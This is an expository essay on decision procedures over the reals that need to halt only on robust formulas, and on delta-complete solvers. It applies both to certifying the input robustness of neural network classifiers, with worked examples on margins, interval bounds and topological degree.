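# Certifying only robust claims about neural networks: a method taken from decision procedures that may never stop

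## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

A decision procedure is an algorithm that takes any statement of a given kind and correctly determines, in finitely many steps, whether it is true. For many kinds of statement about the real numbers, no decision procedure can exist. One response in logic is to require the algorithm to settle only those statements whose truth value doesn't change when the functions in them change slightly. It may run forever on the others. Programs that certify neural networks work on statements of a similar form, about whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer, so this weaker requirement could apply to those programs too.

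Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2018), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, explain the idea with two formulas about the sine function. The first is "some x between −1 and 1 has sin x = 0". It is true because sin 0 = 0, and it stays true if the sine curve shifts or bends a little. Sine is about −0.84 at x = −1 and about 0.84 at x = 1, so any continuous curve that stays within 0.8 of it is still negative at one end and positive at the other, and must cross zero in between. The second formula is "some x between 1 and 2 has sin x = 1". It is also true, since sin(π/2) = 1 and π/2 is about 1.57. But 1 is the highest value sine takes, so replacing 1 with 1.000001 on the right-hand side makes the formula false.

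The formula about sin x = 0 has formula robustness: its truth value stays the same when the functions in it change by a small enough amount. The formula about sin x = 1 lacks this property, which makes it borderline. Franek and colleagues want an algorithm that never answers wrongly and always stops on robust formulas, which they call a quasi-decision procedure. Their reason is that anything people build differs a little from its mathematical design, through "imprecision of production, engineering approximations, unpredictable influences of the environment", so engineers already look for designs that tolerate such differences. A beam that holds its load only if the steel has exactly its nominal strength is a bad beam, and nobody needs an algorithm to decide whether it holds. They concede that this argument does not apply to pure mathematics, where theorems are often not robust.

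### What an algorithm can decide

Tarski (1998), in *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a reprint of a 1951 text, compares a decision method to a recipe that takes no intelligence to follow. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Decision Procedures*, define a decision procedure as one that is both sound and complete. A procedure is sound if every formula for which it returns "valid" is valid, meaning true whatever values its variables take. It is complete if it always stops, and returns "valid" for every valid formula. In their view, unsound procedures are rarely of interest but incomplete ones often are, because a procedure that runs forever on some inputs, or stops with "don't know", may still handle most of the cases that come up. They therefore suggest that completeness can be a matter of degree.

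A family of yes/no questions is undecidable if no algorithm stops with the correct answer on every member of the family. Poonen (2012) distinguishes two senses of "undecidable" in *Undecidable problems*, and this is the more common one. In this sense a single question is never undecidable, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which. Undecidability therefore limits general-purpose tools, but somebody may still be able to settle a particular case.

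Tarski found a decision method for statements about the real numbers that combine polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". The coefficients must be numbers a computer can read exactly, such as fractions. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no such method exists once the sine function is added. Since sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula that uses sine can pick out the whole numbers. A decision method for such formulas could therefore determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do in general. If only the exponential function is added, the known decision algorithm relies on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

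Poonen sketches the construction in a simplified form. Take a polynomial p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) for which no algorithm can tell, given the whole number a, whether p = 0 has a solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Then form the function

L(x) = −2 + 4p(a, x)² + G(a, x) · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. At a whole-number solution the second and third terms vanish, and L = −2. If there is no such solution, L stays above 1 everywhere: at whole-number points p² is at least 1, so L is at least 2, and away from them the factor G makes the sine term large. An algorithm that could tell whether L ever drops below zero would also settle the question about whole numbers, which is impossible. Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, showed that the result does not depend on having π in the formulas.

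This family has no borderline cases, because L either stays above 1 or reaches −2, and a change of up to one half at every point would not affect whether it drops below zero. Restricting the problem to robust formulas is therefore not enough to escape Richardson's theorem. Franek and colleagues also require every variable to range over a closed interval of finite length, which rules out a search through infinitely many whole numbers. Finite ranges alone are not enough either. They point out that an algorithm that decided whether roots exist on bounded domains could compute fixed points that no algorithm can compute. (For narrower families, a finite interval may be enough. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, Laczkovich proves in *Elementary functions* that one can decide whether a function built from x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ by addition and multiplication has a root in a given interval.) Their positive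 result needs both restrictions. Claims about neural networks usually meet the restriction on ranges because they concern inputs near a given input.

### Classifiers and robustness claims

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward neural network as a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One of Bollig's examples is a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three ReLU units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and its output layer adds the first two and subtracts the third. A network in use may have millions of weights, all set by training, and it is then hard to tell what function it computes.

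A classifier has one output, called a score, for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "cat", the label is "dog", with a lead of 0.5 over the closest rival. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the label changes. A few well-chosen changes in brightness might lift "wolf" above "dog". Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give this weakness as a reason for wanting proofs about networks used in safety-critical settings. Unintentional faults, such as the sensor noise and uncleaned data listed in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), are another reason.

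A robustness claim is the statement that every input within a distance r of a given input x₀ gets the same label as x₀. Write c for that label and s_j(x) for the score of class j at input x. As a formula over the real numbers the claim is

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r, then s_c(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for every class j other than c.

The label c is the one the original network assigns to x₀, and it stays fixed even if the scores change. The double bars stand for a distance, which in much of the verification literature is the largest change to any single coordinate. With r = 0.01, every pixel of an image may change by up to 0.01 at the same time. Bollig instead adds up the sizes of the changes, which allows far less total change for the same r. With either distance, the inputs within r of x₀ form a closed and bounded region, the ball around x₀. If the claim is true, the network is input-robust at x₀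 with radius r.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), it can return a proof of the claim, a counterexample (an input in the ball with a different label), or an inconclusive result. A certificate is a verifier's statement that the claim holds. The terms "sound" and "complete" carry over from logic with small adjustments. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one settles every claim it is given. Neither property concerns whether the label is correct. If the network labels a wolf as a dog, a sound verifier may still certify "dog" for the whole ball.

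### Two perturbations and one margin

The word "robust" now has two meanings. Input robustness concerns changes to the input x, which varies within the ball while the network stays fixed. The formula already covers these changes with the words "for all x". The ball's radius r is chosen in advance and may be large. Formula robustness concerns changes to the functions, which shift the scores themselves slightly at every input. It requires the claim as a whole to keep its truth value when these changes are small enough.

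A claim can have formula robustness even when the network is not input-robust. Suppose "wolf" beats "dog" by 2 points at some input in the ball. The network is then not input-robust at x₀, but the claim is robustly false, because no tiny change to the scores would make it true.

Changes to the scores also matter in practice. The deployed network is a program that rounds its numbers and adds them in a particular order, so its scores can differ slightly from those of the ideal function in the formula. We can therefore infer little about the program from a claim whose truth depends on an exact tie between two ideal scores.

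The margin h(x₀, r) distinguishes the cases. It is the smallest value of s_c(x) − s_j(x) over all inputs x in the ball and all classes j other than c, that is, the original label's smallest lead over any other class anywhere in the ball. This minimum exists because the scores are continuous and the ball is closed and bounded. Ren and colleagues state the claim itself as the requirement that the minimum lead be positive throughout the ball, and *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) treats verification as proving a lower bound on the lead.

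If every score changes by at most ε, each difference between two scores changes by at most 2ε, and so does h. If h is positive, the claim is true and stays true as long as ε is below h/2, so it is robustly true. With a margin of 0.3 for the dog photograph, the claim stays true under any error below 0.15 in the scores. If h is negative, some rival's score is higher than c's by |h| at some input in the ball, and it stays higher there as long as ε is below |h|/2, so the claim is robustly false.

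The remaining case is h = 0, where "dog" is never behind a rival in the ball but ties with one at some input. Raising the score for "dog" by ε at every input gives it a lead of at least ε throughout the ball, so the claim becomes true. Lowering the score by ε puts a rival ahead at the tied input, so the claim becomes false. This holds however small ε is, so the claim is borderline. No other value of h makes it borderline.

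Whether a borderline claim counts as true depends on the convention for ties. The formula above requires a strict lead, so a tie makes it false. Bollig assigns a tied input to the lowest-numbered class, and under that rule every input in the ball might still get the label c. Verification researchers are not always careful about ties. Ren and colleagues require a strictly positive minimum in their definition, but their pseudocode stops splitting a problem once the computed bound reaches zero, so it accepts a bound of exactly zero.

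Under the strict reading, h is positive for any true claim, so every true claim is robustly true. This agrees with a lemma of Franek and colleagues that any false formula in the class they study is robustly false. When the ball is a box, the negation of a robustness claim ("some input in the ball gives a rival at least as high a score as c") has the form that the lemma covers. All borderline claims are false under the strict reading, but only because of a tie, so a verifier that never settles them withholds no certificate it should have given. The restriction to robust claims seems to lose little, at least in principle.

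In practice, verifiers rarely compute h exactly. The problem is NP-complete (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026), which means that no known algorithm is fast on all instances, so many verifiers compute a provable lower bound on h instead. If this bound is positive, h is positive too and the certificate is sound. For example, if the true margin is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 yields a certificate, but a bound of −0.2 is inconclusive, even though the claim is robustly true and far from borderline. An inconclusive result may reflect a loose bound or a lack of time, and by itself it is not evidence that h is zero.

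Under the proposal, a neural network verifier must give an answer whenever h differs from zero, but need not give one when h = 0. Undecidability alone cannot justify this restriction, since Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every claim of this kind for ReLU networks with rational weights. The justification would also have to rest on the computation required, on networks with other activation functions, and on the differences between the ideal network and the deployed one.

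The other question is whether certificates keep their meaning when an adversary picks the reference input x₀. Borderline cases look unimportant in engineering because perturbations such as production errors and the weather are not chosen to cause failures, whereas an attacker's are. A robustness claim concerns a single reference input, and the attacker may be the one who supplies it. Global robustness, as in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), instead relates the network's outputs on different inputs to one another. Suppose a verifier has certified the dog photograph x₀ with radius r, and the attacker submits an altered version x′ at distance r from it. The label of x′ is still "dog", but a system that receives only x′ has to examine the ball around x′, and much of that ball lies outside the region that the certificate covers. The margin there may be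 zero or negative, and the attacker may have picked x′ for that reason.

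## Proofs about logic: procedures that may run forever on borderline formulas

Franek and colleagues trace the idea of an algorithm that needs to stop only on robust inputs to a 1999 paper by Fränzle on hybrid systems, in which a digital controller steers a continuous process. Ratschan applied the idea to logic in *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers* (2002). The formulas in that paper combine inequalities with "and", "or", "for all" and "there is" in any order, with every variable confined to a closed interval. The paper's counterpart of robustness is stability. A formula is stable if its truth value stays the same under small enough changes to its constants alone. "For all x, x² + 1 ≥ 0" is stable, but "for all x, x² ≥ 0" is not, because replacing the 0 with any positive number, however small, makes it false.

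Ratschan also gives each formula a numerical degree of truth. An inequality f ≥ g has degree f − g. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. "For all x" takes the lowest value over the range of x, and "there is an x" takes the highest. A formula with a positive degree is true, and one with a negative degree is false. A formula is stable exactly when its degree isn't zero. The two examples have degrees 1 and 0.

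For a robustness claim, the degree of truth is the margin h. So when the ball is a box, Ratschan's method already settles every claim with a non-zero margin. It runs two searches, one to refute the formula and one to refute its negation. Each search splits the variables' intervals into ever smaller pieces and discards pieces on which an inequality provably fails. A search succeeds exactly when the formula it is meant to refute has a negative degree of truth, so neither search ever finishes when the degree is zero.

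*Program Termination*, a chapter in the manual for Ratschan's solver RSolver, says the program will return an answer for every robust formula if the user is "willing to wait long enough". It also says that in practice, if a formula is almost borderline, the computer's ordinary number format may not be precise enough, and the program then stops with an error message.

Equations don't fit into this scheme. Ratschan replaces f = 0 by |f| ≤ ε for a small positive ε, which also holds when f comes close to zero without reaching it. Franek and colleagues wanted to prove that equations have exact solutions.

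### What counts as a small change to a formula

Their definitions start with functions on a box, meaning a product of closed intervals of finite length with rational endpoints. A function f on this box is interval-computable if some algorithm can take any box B inside it and return a box that contains every value of f on B. The returned box may be too large, but for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that whenever B is narrower than δ, the returned box is narrower than ε.

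Interval arithmetic provides such algorithms for any expression built from fractions, π, addition, multiplication, exponentials, sines and square roots. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0, so x² − x lies between −1 and 1. The true range is −0.25 to 0. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x, but it gets closer to the true range as the interval for x narrows.

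Two formulas have the same structure if they differ only in their terms, the expressions on either side of an equals or inequality sign. The distance between them is the largest difference between corresponding terms over the variables' ranges. One of the paper's examples compares "x² − y = xy and x = y" with "x² − y = xy + 1 and x = y²". Both formulas have the same quantifiers, and x and y range from 0 to 1. The four pairs of terms differ by at most 0, 1, 0 and 1/4, so the distance is 1. Formulas with different structures are infinitely far apart, even if they are logically equivalent.

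A formula is ε-robust if every formula at a distance less than ε from it has the same truth value, and robust if it is ε-robust for some ε > 0. A quasi-decision procedure receives a formula together with the algorithms that bound its functions, and must determine the formula's truth value only when the formula is robust.

Under these definitions, any expressible function that stays close enough to the original score function counts as a perturbation, whether or not it comes from a network with slightly different weights. A formula that passes this test therefore tolerates more than small errors in the weights.

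### Bounding, halving and repeating

The core of the procedure is a routine that takes a formula and a width r and returns "true", "false" or "undetermined". It cuts the variables' ranges into boxes no wider than r and bounds the functions on each box. If the routine returns "undetermined", the procedure halves r and calls it again.

The formula "for all x between 0 and 1, x² − x + 0.3 ≥ 0" is true, because the left-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x = 1/2. On the whole interval, interval arithmetic gives bounds of −0.7 and 1.3, which do not show whether the formula is true. After four halvings the pieces have width 1/16, and the lower bound on the piece that starts at 1/2 is still −0.0125. After the fifth, the piece with the smallest lower bound runs from 1/2 to 17/32. There x² is at least 0.25 and x is at most 0.53125, so the left-hand side is at least 0.01875. All 32 lower bounds are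 now positive, so the procedure returns "true".

With 0.2 in place of 0.3, the formula is false, and the procedure detects this at the same width. The left-hand side is at most −0.01875 on the piece from 15/32 to 1/2, and one such piece is enough to refute a "for all". With 0.25, the formula is true but borderline, because the left-hand side touches zero at x = 1/2. On the piece that starts there, the procedure's lower bound is minus the width of the piece. This bound gets closer to zero with every halving but never becomes positive, so the procedure runs forever.

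The procedure can't give a wrong answer, because its bounds contain every value the functions take. If a lower bound is positive, the function is positive everywhere on that piece. This holds even with rounding, as long as the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

The procedure stops on a robustly true formula of this kind because the function on the left-hand side has a positive minimum, m. Interval-computability guarantees that every returned interval is shorter than m once the pieces are small enough, and an interval shorter than m that contains a value of at least m lies above zero. If the formula is robustly false, the function is negative at some point, and a small enough piece around that point has a negative upper bound. The argument needs closed and bounded ranges. On an unbounded range, a function could stay positive and still come arbitrarily close to zero, so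 it would have no minimum.

The routine returns "true" or "false" only for robust formulas, so an answer also proves that the formula is robust. The definition allows a quasi-decision procedure to settle some borderline formulas, but this one runs forever on all of them.

Franek and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm is efficient. They use it to prove a theorem, and they list finding a quasi-decision procedure that is fast in practice as an open problem. In the example above, a minimum of 0.05 took 32 pieces, and a minimum of 0.0005 would take 2,048. The number of variables matters far more. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables, and halving every pixel's range once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

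### Why equations need the topological degree

Bounds on a function's values can show that it is never zero on a box, but they can't show that it is zero somewhere. On any box around a root, however small, the bounds include zero, and they would also fit a function that comes close to zero without reaching it. Strict inequalities don't have this problem because one that holds at a point also holds throughout a small box around it.

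For a continuous function of one variable, a change of sign is enough, as in the example of sin x = 0, and approximate values at the two ends reveal the signs. Lipparini and Ratschan (2023), in *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem*, write the topological degree in this case as

deg(f, [a, b]) = (sign f(b) − sign f(a)) / 2,

where the sign is 1 or −1 and neither end may be a root. The degree is 1 if f changes from negative to positive, −1 if it changes from positive to negative, and 0 if both ends have the same sign. On the interval from −1 to 1 the function x³ has degree 1 and x² has degree 0. Both have a root at zero, but the equation x² = 0 is borderline, since x² + ε has no root for any positive ε. The equation x³ = 0 is robust.

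A non-zero degree also shows how much a function can change and still have a root. Franek and colleagues prove that if f has non-zero degree on a region, every continuous function that differs from f by less than the minimum of |f| on the region's boundary has a root inside the region. The tolerance of 0.8 in the sine example is a case of this.

With n equations in n variables, the degree is a whole number that an algorithm can compute from the values of f on the boundary of the region. For two variables, it counts how many times f(x) circles the origin as x goes once around the boundary. If the degree is not zero, f has a root inside the region. For a complex number z, the equation z² = 0 amounts to two real equations in two real unknowns. Its degree around zero is 2, so its root is robust, unlike the root of x² = 0 on the real line.

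A degree of zero doesn't show whether a function has a root, because the contributions of different roots can cancel. The function x² − 1 has two roots between −10 and 10, yet its degree on that interval is 0. Its degree is −1 on the left half and 1 on the right half, so cutting the interval in two shows that each half contains a root. But a cut can land on a root, as it does when the procedure halves the interval from −1 to 1 to solve sin x = 0, and the degree is then undefined on both halves. The procedure therefore merges neighbouring boxes whenever it can't show that the function is non-zero on the face between them.

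When the formula also contains inequalities, the procedure checks that they hold strictly throughout the region where it has found a non-zero degree. Franek and colleagues prove that a robust solution always produces such a region, so if the formula is robustly true, the boxes eventually become small enough for the test to succeed. If the formula is false, the procedure doesn't need the degree, because the points that solve the equations and the points that satisfy the inequalities form two closed sets with a gap between them, and a small enough box cannot touch both.

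### What the two theorems cover

The building block of Theorem 1 is a statement of the form

there is an x in B with f₁(x) = 0, …, fₙ(x) = 0 and g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, g_k(x) ≥ 0,

where B is a box of m variables and all the functions are interval-computable. The number of inequalities is free. There must be either no equations at all or at least as many equations as variables (n = 0 or n ≥ m). Such blocks may be combined with "and", "or" and "for all x in I", where I is a closed interval with fractions as endpoints. Theorem 1 says that this class of formulas has a quasi-decision procedure.

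The case n > m adds little, because a system with more equations than variables never has a robust solution. For equations, the theorem is therefore mainly useful when n = m. The theorem doesn't cover even the simple formula "there are x and y between 0 and 1 with x − y = 0", which has two variables and one equation. That formula is robustly true, since x − y ranges from −1 to 1.

Theorem 2 shows that the restriction can't simply be dropped. Suppose the language contains all piecewise linear functions that are linear on each cell of a triangular grid and have rational values at the corners. Then no procedure that can learn about the functions only by requesting interval bounds is a quasi-decision procedure for systems with one inequality and arbitrary numbers of equations and variables.

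The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and first widens every interval bound a little, by an amount that shrinks with the box. The procedure can request only finitely many bounds before it stops. If it stopped on a borderline formula, some slightly changed formula with the opposite truth value would also fit all of those bounds. The procedure would give both formulas the same answer and be wrong about one, so it can never stop on a borderline formula with the widened bounds.

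The next step runs the procedure alongside a search through piecewise linear perturbations of size up to 1, on finer and finer grids, for one that leaves the system without a solution. Either the procedure answers "true" or the search succeeds, so together they would always establish either that the system is robustly solvable or that a perturbation of size up to 1 can remove every solution. Franek and Krčál (2014) had already proved in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations* that no algorithm can do this.

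The condition about interval bounds matters for neural networks. An algorithm that can read the corner values of piecewise linear functions can compute the truth value directly, and the second search in the proof relies on this. ReLU networks are piecewise linear and a verifier can normally read their weights, so Theorem 2 does not contradict Bollig's result that an algorithm can decide every robustness claim about them.

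Theorem 2 also holds if the procedure may instead read the functions but must run forever on every borderline formula. It can be harder to tell whether a solution survives small changes than whether one exists. For polynomial equations, Tarski's method determines whether there is a solution, but Franek and Krčál show that no algorithm can, in general, approximate how large a perturbation the solution survives to within any constant factor.

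For languages richer than the piecewise linear one, Franek and colleagues don't know whether Theorem 2 still holds if both conditions are dropped. Particular combinations of equations and variables may also be tractable. For n piecewise linear equations on a domain of dimension d, Franek and Krčál give an algorithm that determines whether a root survives all perturbations of a stated size, provided d is at most 2n − 3, n is even, or n is at most 2. No such algorithm exists if n is odd and at least 3 and d is at least 2n − 2, so the smallest impossible case has three equations on a four-dimensional domain. But the domains in this proof can have complicated shapes, and Franek and Krčál leave the question open for equations on an ordinary box with no inequalities.

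Lipparini and Ratschan extend Theorem 1 to some systems with more variables than equations. Their procedure fixes the surplus variables at suitable values and applies the degree test to the rest. In the example x − y = 0, it could set y to 1/2, which leaves x − 1/2 = 0, where the left side changes sign. The procedure stops on every robustly false system, and on a robustly true one if some choice of fixed values leaves a robust solution. Some robust systems allow no such choice, so it is not a full quasi-decision procedure.

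Lipparini and Ratschan tested a solver based on this approach on 1,931 benchmark problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The best version proved 427 solvable, including 334 of the 1,021 that no other solver had settled. A simpler version, which used grid refinement close to that of Franek and colleagues, proved 323 solvable. The solver first searches numerically for a point that nearly satisfies the formula, then looks for a box around that point with non-zero degree. Rechecking a proof took a median of 0.10% of the time needed to find it.

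### The same statement written differently

Whether a formula is robust depends on how it is written, even when the meaning stays the same. Franek and colleagues give the example "there is an x between 0 and 2 with x − 1 = 0", which is robust because x − 1 changes sign between 0 and 2. Repeating the equation, as in "there is an x between 0 and 2 with x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0", keeps the meaning but makes the formula borderline. The definition allows each copy to change separately, and if the second becomes x − 1.001 = 0, no x satisfies both.

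Splitting f = 0 into f ≤ 0 and −f ≤ 0 causes the same problem, because the two copies of f can be perturbed separately. Franek and colleagues name this as the main weakness of Ratschan's earlier treatment of equations. The δ-complete procedures of Gao and colleagues always stop, but they answer within a tolerance. They also turn equations into inequalities, so they can't prove that an equation has an exact solution.

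Rewriting a formula can also bring it within the scope of Theorem 1. On a box, a single continuous function with any number of variables has a root if it is at most zero at one point and at least zero at another. The formula about x − y = 0 lies outside Theorem 1, but "some x and y give x − y ≥ 0, and some x and y give y − x ≥ 0" lies inside it and is true in exactly the same cases. *Using GPUs And LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (Brix, Walczak and colleagues, 2026) applies this in a solver that looks for solutions by gradient descent, which moves downhill in small steps. One of the paper's benchmarks requires exact roots of long polynomials in up to seven variables. Gradient descent may keep overshooting these roots, so the solver instead looks for one point where the polynomial is negative and another where it is positive.

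### Robustness claims as formulas

Franek and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but their definitions imply that Theorem 1 covers some ways of writing a robustness claim and not others. It covers the claim when written as "for all x in the box, s_c(x) − s_j(x) ≥ 0 for every rival class j", because this contains no equations and no "there is", only inequalities joined by "and" under a "for all". The weights and the ends of the box must be fractions, which is true of any numbers stored in a computer. ReLU and the smooth activation functions built from exponentials are interval-computable.

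This version counts a tie as true, but the procedure returns "true" only after finding a strictly positive lead throughout the box. A "true" answer therefore also proves the strict version of the claim. If the margin is zero, the procedure never stops, whether ties count as true or false.

The method also works for other distances. If the ball isn't a box, we can enclose it in one and write "for all x in the larger box, either ‖x − x₀‖ − r ≥ 0 or the lead is at least 0". For r > 0, this formula is borderline in the same case as before, when h = 0.

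How an inequality is written affects how much change the claim tolerates, but not whether it tolerates any. If s_c(x) − s_j(x) is a single term, a true claim stays true under every change smaller than h. If the inequality is written as s_c(x) ≥ s_j(x), the two scores can change separately and the limit is h/2. Treating each layer's output as a separate term can lower the limit much further, because a later weight of 100 turns an error of 0.001 into one of 0.1. This last version is the closest to a deployed network, which rounds after every operation.

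Verification problems often take the opposite form, a search for a counterexample: "there are x and y with N(x) = y, and y has a bad property". Here N is the network, y is its list of scores, and the bad property is that some rival scores at least as high as c. With d inputs and k scores, the formula has d + k variables but only k equations, so it lies outside Theorem 1. Adding variables for the hidden neurons doesn't help, because each one also adds an equation, so there are still d more variables than equations.

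This makes no difference for certificates. If the network is input-robust, the counterexample formula is false, and Franek and colleagues' proof that false formulas are robustly false works for any number of equations. The part of their algorithm that refutes formulas by covering the ranges with small boxes also works for any number of equations, provided y has a bounded range too. The algorithm therefore eventually certifies every claim with a positive margin, in either form.

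The restriction affects only proofs that a counterexample exists, and substituting N(x) for y easily avoids it by removing the equations, which brings the formula back into the class. Lipparini and Ratschan's method is another way to avoid it. If the margin is negative, some input with fractional coordinates gives a rival a strictly higher score. Fixing x at that input leaves k equations in the k unknown scores, with one robust solution. They state their result for functions without kinks, which excludes ReLU, but the degree test needs only continuity.

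A poor choice of equations can cause more trouble than extra variables. The statement y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The first two imply y(y − z) ≥ 0, so if the third changes to y(y − z) = −ε for any ε > 0, the three conditions have no solution. Every true counterexample formula written this way is therefore borderline, even if the rival leads by a wide margin, and the procedure of Franek and colleagues would never confirm the counterexample. Using the single equation y − ReLU(z) = 0 instead avoids this problem.

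## Proofs about logic: procedures that always stop but answer within a tolerance

If a quasi-decision procedure is still running after a day, its user can't tell whether the formula is borderline or merely slow to settle. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) propose algorithms that always stop, but one of the two possible answers is about a slightly loosened version of the formula. The user sets the amount of loosening by choosing a positive fraction δ.

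### The two permitted answers

Each formula has the form "there are values of the variables, each within an interval of finite length, that satisfy this combination of equations and inequalities". It is satisfiable if such values exist. Gao and colleagues first turn every inequality into an equation with an extra variable, so that g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v ranges from 0 to a number greater than any value of g. The δ-weakening of the formula then replaces each equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ, which in effect relaxes g(x) ≥ 0 to g(x) ≥ −δ.

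A δ-complete procedure must return either "unsatisfiable", meaning that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-satisfiable", meaning that the weakened formula has one. At least one answer is always correct, because any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one. Both are correct when only the weakened formula has a solution, and the procedure may then return either.

The formula "there is an x between 0 and 1 with x² − x + 0.3 = 0" has no solution, because the left-hand side never falls below 0.05. With δ = 0.04, the weakened formula has no solution either, so "unsatisfiable" is the only correct answer. With δ = 0.1, x = 1/2 solves the weakened formula, so both answers are correct. If we replace 0.3 with 0.25, the equation has the solution x = 1/2 but is borderline. The procedure of Franek and colleagues would run forever on it, whereas a δ-complete procedure must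 answer "δ-satisfiable", however small δ is.

### Why such a procedure exists

The proof that these problems are decidable gives an explicit algorithm. For a single equation f = 0, with every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it works as follows.

1. Find a grid spacing so fine that the values of f at any two points closer than this spacing differ by less than δ/4. The tool for this is a modulus of continuity, a rule that converts a desired precision in the output into a sufficient precision in the input, valid on the whole box. Every computable function on a closed and bounded box has a modulus that an algorithm can compute.
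2. Lay a grid with this spacing over the box. It has finitely many points, and every point of the box is closer than the spacing to one of them.
3. Compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If any computed value is smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, answer "δ-satisfiable". Otherwise answer "unsatisfiable".

If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value at that grid point is below 5δ/8, so the point solves the weakened equation. If no computed value is below δ/2, every true value on the grid is at least 3δ/8 in absolute value. Since f changes by less than δ/4 between grid points, |f| stays above δ/8 on the whole box and the equation has no solution. The algorithm only compares fractions, so it never has to determine whether a real number is exactly zero, which no algorithm can do in general.

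For x² − x + 0.3, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so with δ = 0.1 a grid of 65 points, spaced 1/64 apart, is fine enough. The threshold δ/2 is 0.05, which is also the polynomial's exact value at x = 1/2, so evaluation errors, which may be as large as 0.0125, determine which of the two correct answers the procedure returns. With δ = 0.04 the grid has 129 points. Every computed value is at least 0.045, above the threshold of 0.02, so the answer is "unsatisfiable".

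The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 65 points per variable, ten variables already need more than 10¹⁸ points. But checking one proposed point is quick if the functions are quick to evaluate, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Gao and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for formulas with exponential and trigonometric functions. If the formulas may also contain solutions of differential equations that are Lipschitz-continuous (the rate of change differs between two states by at most a constant times the distance between them), the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

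These results assume a limit on how deeply formulas nest functions, because evaluating a long chain of functions can take exponential time. They therefore don't directly cover neural networks of unlimited depth. A companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), allows "for all" and "there is" to alternate, and shows that the difficulty rises with the number of alternations. It also shows that the general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounded ranges or the tolerance is dropped.

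*Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) presents the solver dReal as the practical product of this theory. dReal starts with one box and alternates between pruning and branching, rather than evaluating a grid. Pruning shrinks a box by removing parts that cannot contain a solution. For x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, any y above 2 makes the left-hand side negative, so the solver can cut the range of y to between 0 and 2. When pruning makes no more progress, the solver branches by splitting the box. If pruning eliminates every box, the answer is "unsatisfiable". If a box survives pruning and is narrower than a preset width, the answer is "δ-satisfiable". This minimum width makes the solver stop even on borderline formulas, unlike the interval-halving procedure of Franek and colleagues, which has no minimum width.

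### What the answers prove about a robustness claim

To certify a robustness claim, the user gives the solver the formula that describes a counterexample. The weakened formula can also be satisfied by a near miss, an input at which some rival's score comes within δ of c's. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when the margin h ≤ 0, and the weakened one exactly when h ≤ δ.

| Margin | Is the claim true? | Permitted answers |
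|---|---|---|
| h > δ | yes | "unsatisfiable" |
| 0 < h ≤ δ | yes | either |
| h ≤ 0 | no | "δ-satisfiable" |

The answer "unsatisfiable" proves, with no tolerance, that h is positive, while "δ-satisfiable" proves only that h is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, "δ-satisfiable" could mean that "wolf" beats "dog" by 2 points somewhere in the ball, or that "dog" wins everywhere by at least 0.005.

A user who gets "δ-satisfiable" can halve δ and try again. If the margin for the dog photograph is 0.3 and δ starts at 1, the solver may return "δ-satisfiable" at 1 and at 0.5, but at 0.25 it has to return "unsatisfiable". Repeated halving certifies every claim with a positive margin once δ falls below that margin. If the claim is false, however, the solver returns "δ-satisfiable" at every δ, even if the rival is far ahead. After a hundred such answers, the user still can't rule out that the claim is true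 with a very small margin.

Proving a claim false takes an extra check. The simplest is to evaluate the scores, with guaranteed error bounds, at the point the solver found. If a rival is provably ahead there, the claim is false. But the point may be only a near miss, in which case the check fails to disprove the claim even if a real counterexample lies elsewhere in the ball.

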